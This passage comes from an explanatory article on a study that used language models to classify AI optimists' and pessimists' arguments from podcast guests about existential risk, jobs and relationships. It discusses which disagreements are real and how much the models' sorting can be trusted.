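The models classified the optimist's and the pessimist's conclusions as incompatible in 82.0% of the pairs on existential risk, 36.9% of those on jobs and 25.7% of those on relationships. One person could therefore agree with both sides in most of the pairs on jobs and relationships.

The researchers' summary of the guests' arguments suggests how this happens. Seventeen guests made the optimistic argument that AI will take over routine tasks and free people for creative work. Four made the pessimistic argument that AI will displace people who do routine work, while jobs that need creativity or dexterity last longer. The two predictions are nearly the same, but the pessimists are thinking about the people who can't move into creative work. Similarly, six guests expected AI companions to relieve loneliness, and four warned that companies could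 exploit people's trust in the companions. Both could easily be true of the same product.

On existential risk, eight guests count as optimists because they think the danger comes from people misusing AI, for instance for surveillance or weapons, and not from AI acting on its own. Seven count as pessimists because they fear that a few organizations or governments will use powerful AI to control everyone else, perhaps permanently. Members of the two groups may worry about the same governments.

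Across the three topics, the researchers excluded 72 pairs in which the same guest had reached both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion.

The models' test closely matches the definition of a false disagreement. But the guests weren't answering each other, and many of these pairs might not look like a conflict to a listener. The 63% and 74% therefore don't measure how often people in real arguments have a false disagreement.

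They also don't show that people confuse what will happen with what should happen. In the examples about jobs and companions, both sides make predictions, which are compatible because they concern different workers or different effects. The models labelled each conclusion by topic and attitude, but not as predictive, conditional or normative. To find out how often that confusion explains the disagreement, researchers would have to add those labels and check whether compatible pairs tend to combine a prediction with a recommendation.

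They would also have to make sure that the models separate claims about what AI can do from claims about what it should do. In describing one divergence between Kuyda and Huberman, the models combined the two when they wrote that Huberman rejects the idea that AI "can or should fulfill this relational role". Someone could think that a chatbot can replace a friend and, for that reason, that people shouldn't let it.

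Two people with compatible conclusions about jobs may still disagree about a lot, including how AI will affect wages. The first version of the study counted a pair as disagreeing if either their conclusions or their premises conflicted, and 39 of the 42 pairs on jobs met that standard. This looser standard may not explain the whole difference between the two versions' results, because the later version also used more episodes and found far more conclusions.

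### Can we trust the sorting?

The guests on one podcast don't represent everyone who argues about AI. Koçak and colleagues chose it because the conversations are long and Fridman asks about both technical reasons and values. They acknowledge that the podcast favours scientific and technological arguments. In the first version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. Trade unionists or parents of teenagers would probably talk more about fairness and duty. The method could work just as well on their arguments but might produce very different percentages.

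Values can also influence which topic someone chooses to discuss. A critic who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms may talk about jobs instead. Koçak and colleagues included jobs and relationships partly because critics say we should be debating those, and this lets them compare the debates. But the study never compares that critic with someone who talks about extinction, so it can't detect their disagreement about which problem matters more.

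Such disagreements appear when a guest who cares more about something else discusses extinction. Five guests argued that other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, deserve attention first. Four said that fear of AI doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out real concerns. The true share of value disputes is probably higher than in the study, because many people with those priorities would never bring up extinction.

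A more technical objection is that language models did nearly all the sorting. Two people independently checked 200 of the extracted arguments, from a sample of 30 guests. Neither found any invented content, and for 196 of the arguments, neither had any reservations. That is reassuring about the extraction, but the main results come from the comparison of pairs, which the reviewers didn't check.

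The evidence for that stage is how often the models agreed. All three gave the same answer about whether a pair disagreed for 86% of pairs on existential risk, 76% on jobs and 73% on relationships. DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict about 70% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type in 83% to 87% of cases. However, models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are right.

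The two versions of the study give a better idea of how much the results depend on the method.

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree, existential risk | 95.9% | 82.0% |
| Pairs that disagree, jobs | 92.9% | 36.9% |
| Forecast and causal roots, existential risk | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| Definitional roots, existential risk | 17.3% | 4.0% |
| Evaluative roots, existential risk | 1.2% | 11.1% |
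| Evaluative roots, jobs | 0% | 6.7% |
| Evaluative premises left unstated | Over 90% | 42.5% |

The first version covered fewer episodes and used a looser test for disagreement. It also allowed only one root per pair, so it would not have counted a value dispute that came alongside a bigger factual one. The finding that most disputes about existential risk start from forecasts and causes barely changed in the revision. The shares of value disputes and unstated values changed more, so the 11.1% and 42.5% figures are best treated as approximate.

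The boundaries between types are also blurry. The first version traced LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute to a factual root, whether people can control advanced AI at all. The revised version traces it to forecasts and causes. "Evaluative" is also a broad category. When the models produced labels outside the five types, the researchers reclassified them by hand. They classed one dispute as evaluative even though it was about whether anyone can validly assign a probability to an AI catastrophe, which is a question about evidence, not about what is good. They relabelled only 11 of more than 19,000 divergences on existential risk this way, but the models may have made similar choices elsewhere.

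Finally, the reasons people give in public may not be their real ones. An executive who mainly wants to sell AI might defend it by forecasting new jobs. Koçak and colleagues reply that they analyse only what speakers say, not why they say it. They assume that speakers intend to be coherent, but not that they are honest. This limit is reasonable for a study of arguments, but it means that a forecast at the root of an argument may still be influenced by the speaker's values, since what people want can affect what they expect.

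Evidence about a stated premise may therefore fail to change the speaker's mind. Koçak and colleagues accept this, and say their method is meant to help observers and policymakers more than the people arguing. A voter who can't decide between Altman and Dalio could look up how workers fared after earlier waves of automation, then consider how much instability they would accept for a higher average income. The answers could help the voter even if they persuaded neither Altman nor Dalio.
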